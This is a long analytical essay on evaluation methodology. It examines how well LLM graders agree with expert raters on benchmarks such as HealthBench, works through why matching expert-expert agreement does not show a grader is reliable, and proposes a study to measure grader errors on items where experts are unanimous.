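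Researchers rarely test whether the same person judges the same case the same way twice. Harvey and colleagues cite a count by Abercrombie and colleagues, who found that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a major archive of language research reported such a test. No HealthBench physician judged the same case twice, so an unknown, possibly large, part of the residual disagreement could come from inconsistency within individual physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined the same biopsy repeated their own diagnosis of atypia only 53% of the time.

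Mental health offers a clear example of experts applying different thresholds. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI replies from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. Agreement was poor on all eight, with a single-rater intraclass correlation between 0.09 and 0.30. It was lowest on "boundaries", or how clearly a reply conveys the limits of an AI. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2, because they gave high marks only to replies that explicitly said they came from an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The strict psychiatrist gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that this more lenient one gave a 4.

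A sentence in the rubric saying whether an explicit reminder is necessary would probably have removed most of this disagreement, but someone would have had to decide which psychiatrist was right. Jafari and colleagues consider both standards defensible and doubt that further discussion could settle it. Their evidence comes partly from interviews held after the ratings, in which experts may make their scores sound more principled than they were. Still, inattention can't plausibly produce such a regular pattern.

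The same psychiatrists also lacked information about the patient. They saw one message and one reply, with no history and often no indication of the person's age or support at home. One explained that a reply might be perfect for one patient and harmful for another, and added, "I might imagine a different person than you do." A short patient history would help here. But filling every gap would defeat part of the purpose of a benchmark like HealthBench, since real users leave things out and a good answer may need to ask about them. It would be better to tell physicians what to assume about the user, or to state in the criterion which question the answer must ask.

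Isolating defensible differences of view requires giving experts the same facts and the same choice. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 25 physicians 50 written dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. In one, the physicians chose between holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily and discharging them, a conflict between the patient's safety and freedom. The cases stated the patient's or family's wishes and left little room for postponing the decision. Chance-corrected agreement among the physicians was 0.24, and in 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option.

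Chandak and colleagues designed these cases to be divisive, so we can't tell from them how often such conflicts arise in ordinary grading. But the cases do show that experts can still disagree when they have full information and a clear question. Picking a single correct answer in such a case means adopting someone's values. If 14 of the 25 physicians would discharge a patient and 11 would not, a benchmark that scores against the majority will count 11 qualified physicians as wrong.

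## What does it show if a grader agrees with experts as well as they agree with each other?

Experts disagree so often that researchers rarely expect a grader to match them perfectly. Many instead conclude that a grader is as good as an expert if it agrees with experts as often as they agree with each other. For example, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) compares an LLM pipeline's labels with those of three domain experts. The pipeline agreed with the experts 95.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 92.6% of the time. The paper concludes that the pipeline operates within the range of expert judgment. That may well be true, but the pipeline's higher agreement rate isn't enough to show it.

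### Expert-expert agreement is not a ceiling

Suppose a share $p$ of all qualified experts would mark an answer "met". Two experts chosen at random agree if both say "met" or both say "unmet", so

$$P(\text{two experts agree}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

A grader that always gives the more common verdict agrees with a random expert more often:

$$P(\text{grader and expert agree}) = \max(p,\ 1-p)$$

At $p = 0.7$, these are 0.58 and 0.70. The grader's advantage is $(2p-1)(1-p)$ when $p$ is at least one half. It peaks at 12.5 points when $p$ is 0.75 and disappears when the experts are unanimous or evenly divided.

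A grader can match or exceed the level of agreement among experts without any knowledge that the experts lack. It only has to avoid minority opinions, which every expert sometimes holds. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to choosing agreement measures, also rejects the idea that human agreement is an upper limit, but its reason is that models can be more reliable than people.

The same arithmetic applies if the answer has one correct verdict and each expert independently finds it 70% of the time. A grader that is always right will agree with an expert 70% of the time, and two experts will agree with each other 58% of the time. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) distinguishes a model's accuracy on the true labels, which nobody observes, from its agreement with human labels, and notes that many benchmarks have confused the two. Agreement rates alone can't show whether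 a grader is correcting the experts' mistakes or siding with the majority on a matter of opinion.

### Two graders with the same score

If experts are unanimous on half of the answers in a set and split 70/30 on the other half, the agreement between experts is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.58 = 0.79$.

Grader A is right on every unanimous item and follows the majority on 70% of the split ones. Grader B always follows the majority on split items but is wrong on 12% of the unanimous ones. The table's first three columns show agreement with a randomly chosen expert, and the last shows agreement with the majority verdict.

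| | Unanimous items | Split items | All items | All items, against the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Grader A | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Grader B | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.94 |

Grader A is indistinguishable from another expert. Out of 1,000 answers, grader B contradicts every expert on 60, which in medicine could mean passing answers that no physician would accept. It offsets those errors exactly by siding with the majority on items where the experts split. Correcting for chance doesn't separate the two graders, because both have a kappa of 0.58 if the verdicts are evenly divided between "met" and "unmet". Using the majority verdict as the reference makes grader B look better than any individual expert.

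Grader B is as bad as a grader with a score of 0.79 can be. The highest possible score on this set is 0.85, so a grader at 0.79 has lost at most 0.06 through errors on unanimous items. Those items are half the set, so it gets at most 12% of them wrong. This limit gets much higher as the share of split items grows.

| Share of items split 70/30 | Expert-expert agreement | Highest possible grader-expert agreement | Maximum error rate on unanimous items if the two agreement rates are equal |
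|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.92 | 0.94 | 3% |
| 50% | 0.79 | 0.85 | 12% |
| 80% | 0.66 | 0.76 | 48% |

When a grader agrees with experts as often as they agree with each other, the result is fairly reassuring if the experts seldom disagree, but it shows almost nothing if they usually do. If experts disagree on more items under expert-level criteria, a grader can make more indefensible errors on those criteria and still appear to match the experts.

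The LLM pipeline at the start of this section does well by this reasoning. If all three experts gave yes-or-no labels to every item, 92.6% agreement means they split two to one on about 11% of items. The highest agreement any grader could reach with them would then be 96.3%. The pipeline reached 95.7%, so its labels can have differed from the experts' on less than 1% of the items where the experts were unanimous. This small gap from 96.3% supports the paper's conclusion, and beating 92.6% adds little further support.

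### How uncertain labels flatter a grader

Elangovan and colleagues found the same problem in real data. For one of their datasets, MNLI, five people and Claude 3 Sonnet judged whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha.

| People who chose the same label | Share of items | Alpha among people | Alpha between Sonnet and the majority |
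|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Five of five | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Over the whole dataset, Sonnet seems to match people slightly better than they match each other. But when all five people chose the same label, Sonnet chose a different one 11% of the time, about as often as grader B. This task requires no specialised knowledge, but expert ratings of news summaries show a similar pattern. For relevance, alpha was 0.40 among the three experts and 0.38 between Mistral Large and their median score. On the summaries that all three experts scored identically, Mistral's alpha was only 0.43.

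Part of this contrast comes from the method. Sorting items by how much people agreed guarantees an alpha of 1.00 among them in the top group, and even another careful person would score lower. A fairer comparison would be with an extra expert whose scores weren't used in the sorting. Small panels can also be unanimous by chance. If the profession is split 70/30 on an item, three experts will all give the same verdict 37% of the time, and five will 17% of the time. A grader that contradicts a unanimous panel may therefore sometimes be giving the verdict that a real minority of experts would give.

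Elangovan and colleagues also simulated a labeller that answers at random. If two people disagree on a yes-or-no item, any third answer must match one of them, so even a random answer agrees with people more than they agree with each other on that item. With enough such items, a random labeller can look about as good as a human one.

Because labels are uncertain, they also compare whole distributions of scores instead of relying on a single reference score. In their example, three people score one text 2, 2 and 3, a second text 1, 2 and 2, and a third 2, 3 and 3. A good model scores the texts 3, 1 and 2, matching at least one person on each text. A poor model scores them 1, 3 and 4, matching nobody on any text. Every model score is one point from the median of the people's scores for that text, so alpha is −0.06 for both models. Kendall's tau is higher for the poor model, at 0.82 compared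 with 0 for the good one. Binned divergence, for which lower is better, is 0.56 for the good model and 0.65 for the poor one.

On the invented set above, grader A has a perfect binned divergence of 0, and grader B is only slightly worse at 0.016. A grader that followed the majority on every split item and erred on 30% of the unanimous ones would also get 0, because its errors would produce the same mix of verdicts as the experts' disagreements. Binning by the median score doesn't separate unanimous items from split ones. Elangovan and colleagues therefore also recommend reporting results by level of human agreement, using several measures, and plotting the scores. One of their plots shows that Mistral almost never gave a summary a 5 for coherence, although the experts' median was 5 for over 24% of summaries.

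Zyska and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's QWA with the instructors who graded during the course was 0.82, compared with about 0.77 between instructors on the same 31 criteria. They recognise that this doesn't show the model grades better than an instructor, and rely on binned divergence instead.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a formal way to decide whether a model can replace a human annotator. They recommend at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. For verdicts on a criterion, the test works as follows:

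1. Set one expert aside.
2. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining experts that the grader matches, and the share that the set-aside expert matches.
3. Give a point to whichever has the higher share, or to both if they tie.
4. Average each side's points over all the items.
5. Use a paired t-test to check whether the grader's average is significantly above the expert's average minus an allowance, $\varepsilon$, which reflects how much cheaper the grader is. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for trusted experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
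6. Repeat this for each expert, with a correction for running several tests. The grader passes if it wins against at least half of the experts.

With three experts and a yes-or-no criterion, this amounts to comparing grader-expert and expert-expert agreement. If the two remaining experts disagree, any verdict matches exactly one of them, so the item is a tie. If they agree, only a matching verdict earns a full share. The difference in average points therefore equals the difference in agreement with the remaining experts. The grader wins if it trails the set-aside expert by significantly less than $\varepsilon$.

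Given enough items, graders A and B would thus both pass, but some much worse graders would too. A grader that follows the majority on every split item but gets 30% of the unanimous ones wrong has an agreement of 0.70, nine points below the experts. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, it would usually pass a test on 200 items.

Passing the test can justify replacing one member of a panel, if the researcher has decided in advance how much agreement to give up for the lower cost. The test is more rigorous than judging by eye whether a kappa of 0.6 is good enough, but it can't show that the grader's mistakes resemble an expert's, or that the experts' consensus is correct. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, the ideal grader under their test always gives the majority verdict. That suits a benchmark meant to reflect consensus, but not a task where a lone expert may have noticed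 a danger the others missed. For subjective tasks, they suggest giving more weight to minority verdicts.

The outcome also depends heavily on $\varepsilon$. In their experiments on ten datasets, almost all models failed when $\varepsilon$ was below 0.05, and almost all passed when it was above 0.3. They also warn that a grader may pass because the human annotators are weak, so researchers should report how well the humans agree and choose a smaller $\varepsilon$ when agreement is low.

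Skewed scores can be just as misleading. In the news summaries, 89% of the experts' scores for factual consistency were 5. A small Mistral model also gave mostly 5s and passed on that criterion, even though its scores across all four criteria barely correlated with the experts'. Calderon and colleagues propose weighting each item in inverse proportion to how common its majority score is.

The test is most informative when researchers run it separately on each criterion. When experts assessed replies to queer teenagers on ten qualities, every model passed the test on sensitivity, but none passed on four other qualities. Calderon and colleagues note that the models often struggled with qualities that require emotional intelligence or an understanding of context.

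Researchers can also conclude too much when a grader passes this test. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), three graduate students and an LLM grader each labelled 50 items for each of two tasks. The grader won against two of the three students on one task and all three on the other, and the paper concludes that LLM graders can reliably substitute for people on these tasks. But a type of mistake that affects 2% of items has a 36% chance of not appearing in a sample of 50.

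Baumartz and colleagues used this test on the German students' answers. They counted a criterion as passed if at least one combination of model and prompt could replace half of the human raters. Only 42% of the 5,787 combinations they evaluated passed, and this figure is a better guide than the number of criteria passed to what a teacher could expect from a setup chosen without testing.

*AltRA-Test* (2026), a newer version, doesn't require the same people to label every item, so it would suit data like HealthBench's. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws several human labels for each, and replaces one of them with the grader's. The grader passes if agreement within these mixed panels is not meaningfully lower than within the all-human panels. About 100 items are often enough. With two-member panels, however, the test again compares grader-expert agreement with expert-expert agreement,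 and it still can't distinguish grader A from grader B.

### When experts have seen the grader's scores

All these comparisons assume that the experts scored independently of the grader. In the second year of the *Exposía* course, Qwen3-14B filled in scores for some instructors before they graded, with a short justification for each score. Those instructors' final scores were identical to the model's in 2,278 of 2,602 cases (88%). The model also scored drafts that other instructors graded without seeing its scores, and 77% of their scores were identical to the model's.

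If seeing the scores caused the whole difference, it prevented nearly half of the disagreements. Using the assisted instructors as the reference would then overestimate the model's independent agreement by about 11 points. Two instructors who saw the same suggestions would probably also agree more with each other, so comparing their agreement with the model to their agreement with each other wouldn't reveal the overestimate.

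The size of the effect is uncertain because Zyska and colleagues assigned the condition by instructor, not by draft. The assisted instructors may already have graded more like the model. Some changes may also have been improvements, if the suggestions helped an instructor notice something they had missed. Randomly assigning the condition by draft, and having an instructor who hadn't seen the model's scores regrade a sample, would help separate these explanations. When Zyska and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on the second year's drafts, they used only those graded without visible suggestions. Each of those drafts had only one human grading, so the model's agreement with experts couldn't be compared with the experts' agreement with each other.

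### When graders agree with one another

Agreement among models is cheaper to measure than agreement with experts, and *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?* (2024) found some support for using it as a substitute. Models tended to agree more with people on tasks where they agreed more with each other, with a rank correlation of 0.65. The exception was judging whether summaries of code were concise, where models agreed closely with each other but not with people, whose agreement among themselves was only 0.24.

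*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) found a wider gap in astronomy. The study takes research questions generated from papers published up to 2020 and checks what became of them in later papers. A judge reads abstracts and labels each question as answered, partially addressed, posed by others but still open, or not addressed. Five models and two human annotators (a non-expert and a professional annotation team) labelled 90 questions.

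| Pair | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Non-expert and professional team | 0.17 |
| Each model and the professional team | 0.17 to 0.26 |
| Each model and the non-expert | −0.03 to 0.10 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.60 |

If matching human-human agreement were enough, every model here would qualify when compared with the professional team, but none would when compared with the non-expert. Judging the two frontier models by their agreement with each other would make them look even better, since it is more than three times as high as agreement between the humans. The human figure doesn't measure how well astronomers agree, because one annotator was a non-expert. Mao suggests that the two annotators differed partly in how sceptical they were about whether a question had been substantially resolved.

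Models can also agree because they share a labeling tendency. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo had the highest kappa of any pair, 0.71, but they used the label "answered" only 2 and 4 times, while GPT-4.1 used it 25 times.

Mao learned more about GPT-4.1 from a check that required no human labels. Given the right abstracts, the model found that later research had engaged with 74% of the questions. When Mao swapped in abstracts retrieved for a different question, that fell to 20%. The model was clearly responding to the evidence, although it sometimes gave credit based on the wrong abstracts. Mao blames the labels for the low agreement with people and proposes replacing them with fewer labels based on checkable conditions. Human annotators would have to agree on the new labels before anyone used them to evaluate a grader.

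## Do graders err where experts disagree?

Graders A and B agree with experts equally often but make errors on different answers. To tell which one a real grader resembles, we need to know which answers it gets wrong. Several studies conclude that graders struggle where people do, but that can mean two different things.

Criterion-level mirroring means that graders and experts agree least on the criteria that divide experts most. Within a single criterion, the grader may also err on the same answers that divide the experts, which is item-level mirroring. A criterion's QWA in *Exposía*, for example, is an average over all the drafts, so we can't tell from it which drafts caused the disagreement.

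Criterion-level mirroring doesn't imply item-level mirroring. Let $s$ be the share of answers that split the experts, $e$ the grader's error rate on unanimous answers, and $a$ its agreement with a random expert on split ones. Then

$$\text{agreement} = (1-s)(1-e) + s\,a$$

Suppose $e$ is 0.05 and $a$ is 0.58, the agreement another expert would reach on answers where experts split 70/30. If $s$ is 0.2 on one criterion and 0.5 on another, agreement falls from 0.88 on the first to 0.77 on the second, although the grader is no worse on either kind of answer. A grader with B's pattern of errors could also score 0.77 on the second criterion.

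### Why some mirroring is automatic

When two experts split on a yes-or-no criterion, any verdict a grader gives will match one and contradict the other, so a grader scored against one of them at random will be marked wrong 50% of the time. This makes more accurate graders seem to "mirror" expert disagreement more strongly. A grader that errs on 5% of the answers experts agree on will seem ten times as likely to err where they disagree, while one that errs on 25% will seem only twice as likely.

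Using the majority verdict as the reference doesn't solve this. Suppose every answer in a set divides the profession 70/30, the grader always gives the more common verdict, and three randomly drawn experts judge each answer. Measured against the majority of the three, the grader is wrong on 7% of the answers where they are unanimous and 30% of those where they split. This gap appears even though every answer is equally contentious, because a panel that splits two to one is more likely to have a majority that differs from the profession's.

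Two tests avoid this problem. One measures the grader's error rate on answers where the experts are unanimous. The other checks whether the grader's uncertainty rises when experts disagree. Researchers can measure that uncertainty from the probabilities the grader assigns to each score, from disagreement among several graders, or from how often the grader chooses an "unsure" option.

### Criteria that divide people

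The clearest evidence on individual criteria comes from law. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three law-trained annotators read 220 US Supreme Court opinions and answered 14 questions about the reasoning in each, such as whether it followed the text of a law or its purpose. Each question had two opposing answers and a third option, "Unknown/Hard to Say". Ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered the same questions.

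The task requires expertise. All three annotators had studied jurisprudence, and each needed more than an hour per case. But they were graduates or students rather than practising lawyers, and they agreed with one another only 69% of the time.

The models agreed most with the annotators (75% to 79%) on the same five questions where the annotators agreed most with each other (76% to 81%). The annotators agreed least on whether an opinion favoured formal or substantive equality (50.8%) and whether it favoured limited or active government (53.3%). On those questions, the models agreed with them 48.2% and 53.7% of the time.

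The scores could have been higher despite the disagreement among annotators. On the equality question, a model that always gave the annotators' most common answer would have agreed with them 67% to 75% of the time, depending on how often all three differed. The models differed from a typical annotator about as much as another annotator did. One possible reason is that many cases have little to do with equality, so readers must decide whether a faint hint is enough to choose a side.

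Counselling is an apparent counterexample. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), Chi, Ganesan and colleagues studied AI replies to people who had posted about their distress on Reddit. Two experts from a professional counselling programme and two LLMs, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, scored the same 60 replies on three qualities. "Soothe" is emotional comfort, "Reframe" is offering another way to see the situation, and "Endorse" is agreeing with the user's account of who or what is to blame.

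Endorse looks like an expert-level criterion, because lay raters, by majority vote, detected only 18 of the 30 instances that both experts had marked. The experts disagreed about Endorse far more than about the other two qualities, but the models agreed with the experts' average score almost as well on it as on the others. The table gives quadratic weighted kappa, with Qwen first and Claude second where there are two figures.

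| Quality | Between experts | Models and the experts' average | Models and a single expert (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 0.80 | 0.67, 0.72 | 0.64, 0.68 |
| Reframe | 0.69 | 0.71, 0.65 | 0.65, 0.60 |
| Endorse | 0.40 | 0.63, 0.65 | 0.53, 0.54 |

Chi and colleagues warn that these figures don't show the models outperforming the experts, because averaging two experts' scores removes some of each one's idiosyncrasies. The last column therefore estimates each model's agreement with a single expert. It multiplies the model's agreement with the experts' average by $\sqrt{(1+r)/2}$, where $r$ is the agreement between the experts, and assumes that weighted kappa behaves roughly like a correlation. The correction is largest for Endorse, where the experts differ most.

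After the correction, the models agree least with the experts on Endorse, where the experts also agree least with each other, but the drop is much smaller for the models. The sample is too small to conclude more, since the 95% confidence interval for the experts' agreement on Endorse runs from 0.04 to 0.64. The two models agreed with each other about equally on all three qualities, at 0.75 to 0.78, so whatever made the experts disagree on Endorse didn't affect the models' agreement with each other.

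### Answers that divide people

*CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best item-level evidence that graders err where experts disagree. Volunteers from 62 communities wrote riddles in their own languages, and 28 model configurations tried to solve them. One German riddle asks for the name of "the German 9/11". The reference answer is "Schicksalstag", or day of fate, a name for 9 November, the date of several turning points in German history. A native speaker gave no credit to a model that answered "9. November", because that is the date and not its name, but another native speaker might have given partial credit.

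Two native speakers independently scored 4,018 answers, which two LLM graders, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, also scored. When the LLM graders disagreed about whether an answer was correct, the native speakers also disagreed 27% of the time, 8.4 times the rate for the other answers (about 3%). On the full scale from 0 to 3, the native speakers disagreed on 39% of the answers that the LLM graders disagreed on, 5.1 times the rate for the other answers.

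This comparison avoids the automatic effect because it compares disagreement between graders with disagreement between people, and never counts a mismatch between a grader and a person. Neither kind of disagreement has to lead to the other. Some of the ratio probably comes from answers so bad that everyone marks them wrong. Some could also come from differences between communities, since kappa between native speakers ranged from 0.59 for Ukrainian to 1.00 for Luganda.

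Disagreement between LLM graders is still a poor way to find all the contentious answers. If the two graders disagreed on about 11% of answers or fewer, they agreed on most of the answers that divided people.

The riddles call for cultural knowledge rather than professional training. About a third of the writers who answered a survey thought their riddles relied mostly on well-known facts, and only 3% thought they required niche knowledge. The graders and the native speakers saw the reference answer, so they did not have to solve the riddle and needed local knowledge mainly to recognise correct answers that differed from the reference.

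*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports the same pattern with 13 models that labelled texts as positive or negative for some property. If a share $p$ of the models chooses the positive label, the study measures their disagreement as

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

$H$ is 0 if all the models agree, 0.39 if one of the 13 differs from the rest, and almost 1 if they split seven to six. On average, it was substantially higher for texts on which human coders disagreed.

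In the legal study, Zheng and colleagues sorted the questions about each opinion by whether the three annotators were unanimous, split two to one, or all chose different options. Every model answered "Unknown/Hard to Say" more often when the annotators split two to one than when they were unanimous, and most often when all three differed.

Part of this follows from the format. The three annotators had only three options, so whenever they all differed, one must have chosen "Unknown/Hard to Say". Many of the two-to-one splits may also have included that answer. A model that chose it whenever an opinion contained little evidence would choose it more often on these questions, even if it couldn't predict which ones would divide annotators. A cleaner test would use only the questions on which annotators chose opposite sides and none chose "Unknown/Hard to Say".

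For most models, the most common mismatch was that the model was unsure and the annotator chose a side, which Zheng and colleagues regard as a mild error. But for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the most common mismatch was that the two chose opposite sides, so uncertainty explains less of the disagreement for some of the strongest models.

### Is a single grader less certain when people disagree?

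Running several graders is expensive, so it would be useful if one grader's uncertainty predicted disagreement among people. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. A language model assigns a probability to every possible score before it outputs one. The paper used the standard deviation of this distribution to measure the grader's uncertainty and correlated it with the standard deviation of the human scores.

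On 961 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, whose questions range from creative writing to mathematics, GPT-4o's correlations were between 0.19 and 0.27. Llama's were between 0.14 and 0.24 when it scored the answers, but about zero when it chose the better one. The next table shows the correlations for 1,000 chatbot responses from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which several people rated each response on five qualities.

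| Quality | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Coherence | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Helpfulness | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Complexity | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Verbosity | −0.01 | 0.01 |

Human scores and model scores both varied about as much on complexity and verbosity as on the other qualities, so a lack of disagreement doesn't explain the zeros for those two. Perhaps people differ over how long an answer should be because of personal taste, which can't be inferred from the answer, whereas a doubtful factual claim makes both human and model scores less consistent.

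These correlations probably understate the relationship, because the spread of human ratings is a rough measure when each response has only a few. Both models are also old, and nobody has repeated the test on current graders.

When GPT-4o explained its reasoning before scoring MT-Bench answers one at a time, the average spread of its scores fell from 0.116 to 0.041 on a scale of 0 to 1. The explanation commits the model to one reading, so most of its uncertainty has disappeared by the time it gives a score. Researchers who ask for an explanation and record one score may therefore underestimate how uncertain the grader was.

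LLM graders' verdicts also vary for reasons unrelated to the answer. In *Whose Gold?* (2026), a grader gave the same verdict on just 47.2% of 500 items when only the output format changed.

*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) separates a grader's uncertainty into disagreement among experts (aleatoric uncertainty) and the grader's lack of information about their judgments (epistemic uncertainty). Even a perfect measure of total uncertainty would mix the two. Suppose a grader gives even odds that a random physician would pass an answer, so its total uncertainty is one bit. If the grader has good evidence that physicians are evenly divided, all of that uncertainty is aleatoric. If it predicts that they would be unanimous but cannot predict whether they would pass or fail the answer, all of it is epistemic.

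Expert-level criteria could easily raise both kinds of uncertainty at once. If a grader is less certain on these criteria, the cause may be real disagreement among experts or the grader's own lack of domain knowledge. Asking the grader how confident it is won't help much to distinguish the two. In an experiment with dice whose bias the researchers knew, a frontier model's stated confidence did not predict its actual error.

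### Errors on answers that experts agree about

Few studies report how often a grader is wrong when the experts are unanimous, but *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) does. It examines how models respond when a user challenges an answer. Llama 3.3 70B read each conversation and decided whether the model had maintained its original claim, modified it, abandoned it or replaced it. One expert labelled 320 of the conversations, and a second expert labelled 100 of those.

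The experts agreed on 69 of the 100 conversations. The grader gave their label on only 31 of those (44.9%) and contradicted both experts on the other 38. It still did well by the usual comparison, since its kappa with the first expert was 0.52 and the experts' kappa with each other was 0.54.

The two kappas look alike partly because they come from different samples. On the 100 conversations that both experts labelled, the experts agreed with each other 69% of the time. The grader could have agreed with an expert on those conversations at most 46.5% of the time on average, even if it sided with one of them whenever they disagreed. Its 70.9% agreement with the first expert comes from all 320 conversations, so it must have agreed with that expert much more often on the other 220. Alnasser and colleagues don't explain why.

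Most of the errors are about degree. When "maintained" and "modified" count as one label and "abandoned" and "replaced" as another, the grader matches the experts' shared label 85.2% of the time. Deciding whether a model softened its claim or just repeated it politely takes careful reading and familiarity with the coding scheme, but little knowledge of health or law. The grader had the same written scheme as the experts. The experts seem to have drawn the line in a similar place, but the scheme apparently didn't make clear to the grader where that was.

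Even graders with a low overall error rate can err where experts agree. In *MKA*, the grader contradicted the expert majority on 3.8% of criteria. The experts were so rarely divided that over 90% of these errors must have been on criteria where they were unanimous, so expert disagreement on the same criteria can't explain most of the errors.

Some of these errors may arise because the criterion seems clear. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines the most confident errors of Jev, a cheaper alternative to an LLM grader, and finds that LLM graders tended to make the same ones. The paper suggests that the criterion's wording pointed plainly to one verdict, so every grader reached it, but the human label departed from the wording. On HealthBench, the physicians were unanimous on all 12 of Jev's most confident errors. This is partly expected, because most HealthBench cases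 have only two physicians, and in those cases a grader can contradict a majority only when both agree. Still, these errors show that a confident grader can be wrong when physicians agree.

Adding graders gives limited protection. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten LLM graders. With $n$ graders and an average correlation of $\rho$, the equivalent number of independent graders is

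$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1+9\times 0.21} \approx 3.5$$

The correlation was even higher among the accurate frontier models, including models from different companies.

Models can make the same errors without sharing a flaw. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) tested 32 models on everyday inferences between sentences. In one dataset, all 32 contradicted the human label on 38 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been far below one. The paper notes that some items may be harder than others, which would make errors cluster even if the models had nothing in common. Some of the human labels may also be wrong.

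### Which way the errors lean

Errors that lean one way can change a benchmark's results. The two graders in *CulturalRiddles* shared about two-thirds of their errors, and those errors leaned in two directions.

The graders were lenient towards the strongest models. Both graders accepted 9.0% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that native speakers had rejected, and 6.9% of those from GPT-5.5. They didn't know which model had written an answer, and one grader was made by a different company from either model, so favouritism towards a related model can't be the whole explanation. A strong model's wrong answers are probably more plausible. Gemini 3.1 Pro got about a fifth of the riddles wrong, so this leniency would add nearly two percentage points to its score if the graders replaced people entirely.

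The graders were also too strict about correct answers that differed from the reference. Each grader rejected 25% to 29% of these, compared with about 5% of the answers that people had marked simply as correct. The graders may well have lacked the local knowledge to recognise another valid name. But most of the answers had only one human label, so a second native speaker might have agreed with the graders on some of them.

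Graders may also lean towards lay opinion. *Whose Gold?* uses MultiPref, a dataset in which crowd workers and experts compared the same AI answers. Three open models agreed more with the crowd's majority than with the experts'. When the two majorities differed, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sided with the crowd on 46.3% of items, with the experts on 34.0%, and with neither on the rest. The gap was smaller for the other two models. This lean is modest, but GPT-4 similarly agreed more with lay people than with dietitians and psychologists. *Whose Gold?* suggests, but did not test, that models pick up crowd preferences because developers often train them on judgments from paid crowd workers.

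### A study that would settle the matter

None of these studies compares error rates on unanimous items across levels of required expertise. The legal data come closest to allowing this comparison, because they preserve every label from three trained annotators per opinion. Zheng and colleagues score the models against unanimous labels, but they treat "Unknown/Hard to Say" as the correct answer wherever the annotators differed, so the score mixes unanimous and disputed items. All 14 of their questions also require legal training, so the data include no easier questions for comparison.

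A suitable study would start with criteria that several people had independently sorted by how much expertise they require. At least three experts would then judge each answer without seeing the grader's verdicts. All the criteria should use the same scale and similar wording, since Huynh and colleagues found that changes to a rubric alone can shift agreement. Each level of expertise would need plenty of unanimous passes and unanimous failures, so that a grader couldn't do well by passing everything.

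The researchers would mainly report the grader's error rate at each level on answers where the experts are unanimous, with wrongful passes and wrongful failures reported separately. To have the conventional 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%, they would need about 430 unanimous answers per level. If experts split on half of the answers at the highest level, the researchers would need about 860 answers there, or nearly 2,600 expert verdicts.

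A fourth expert should judge the same answers, because three experts can be unanimous by chance. Suppose the whole profession agrees on half of the answers and splits 70/30 on the rest. A fourth expert would then contradict about 9% of the first three experts' unanimous verdicts. A grader that contradicted 9% of those verdicts would be no worse than the fourth expert on this measure, but one that contradicted 20% would be clearly worse.

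If the grader's error rate on unanimous answers stayed level while the share of split answers rose, disagreement among experts would account for most of the fall in agreement. If that error rate rose faster than the fourth expert's, the grader would be misgrading expert-level answers that experts grade correctly. The researchers could then regrade those answers twice, once with only the missing facts added to the prompt and once with only a statement of the experts' threshold for meeting the criterion, to see which addition removes the errors.
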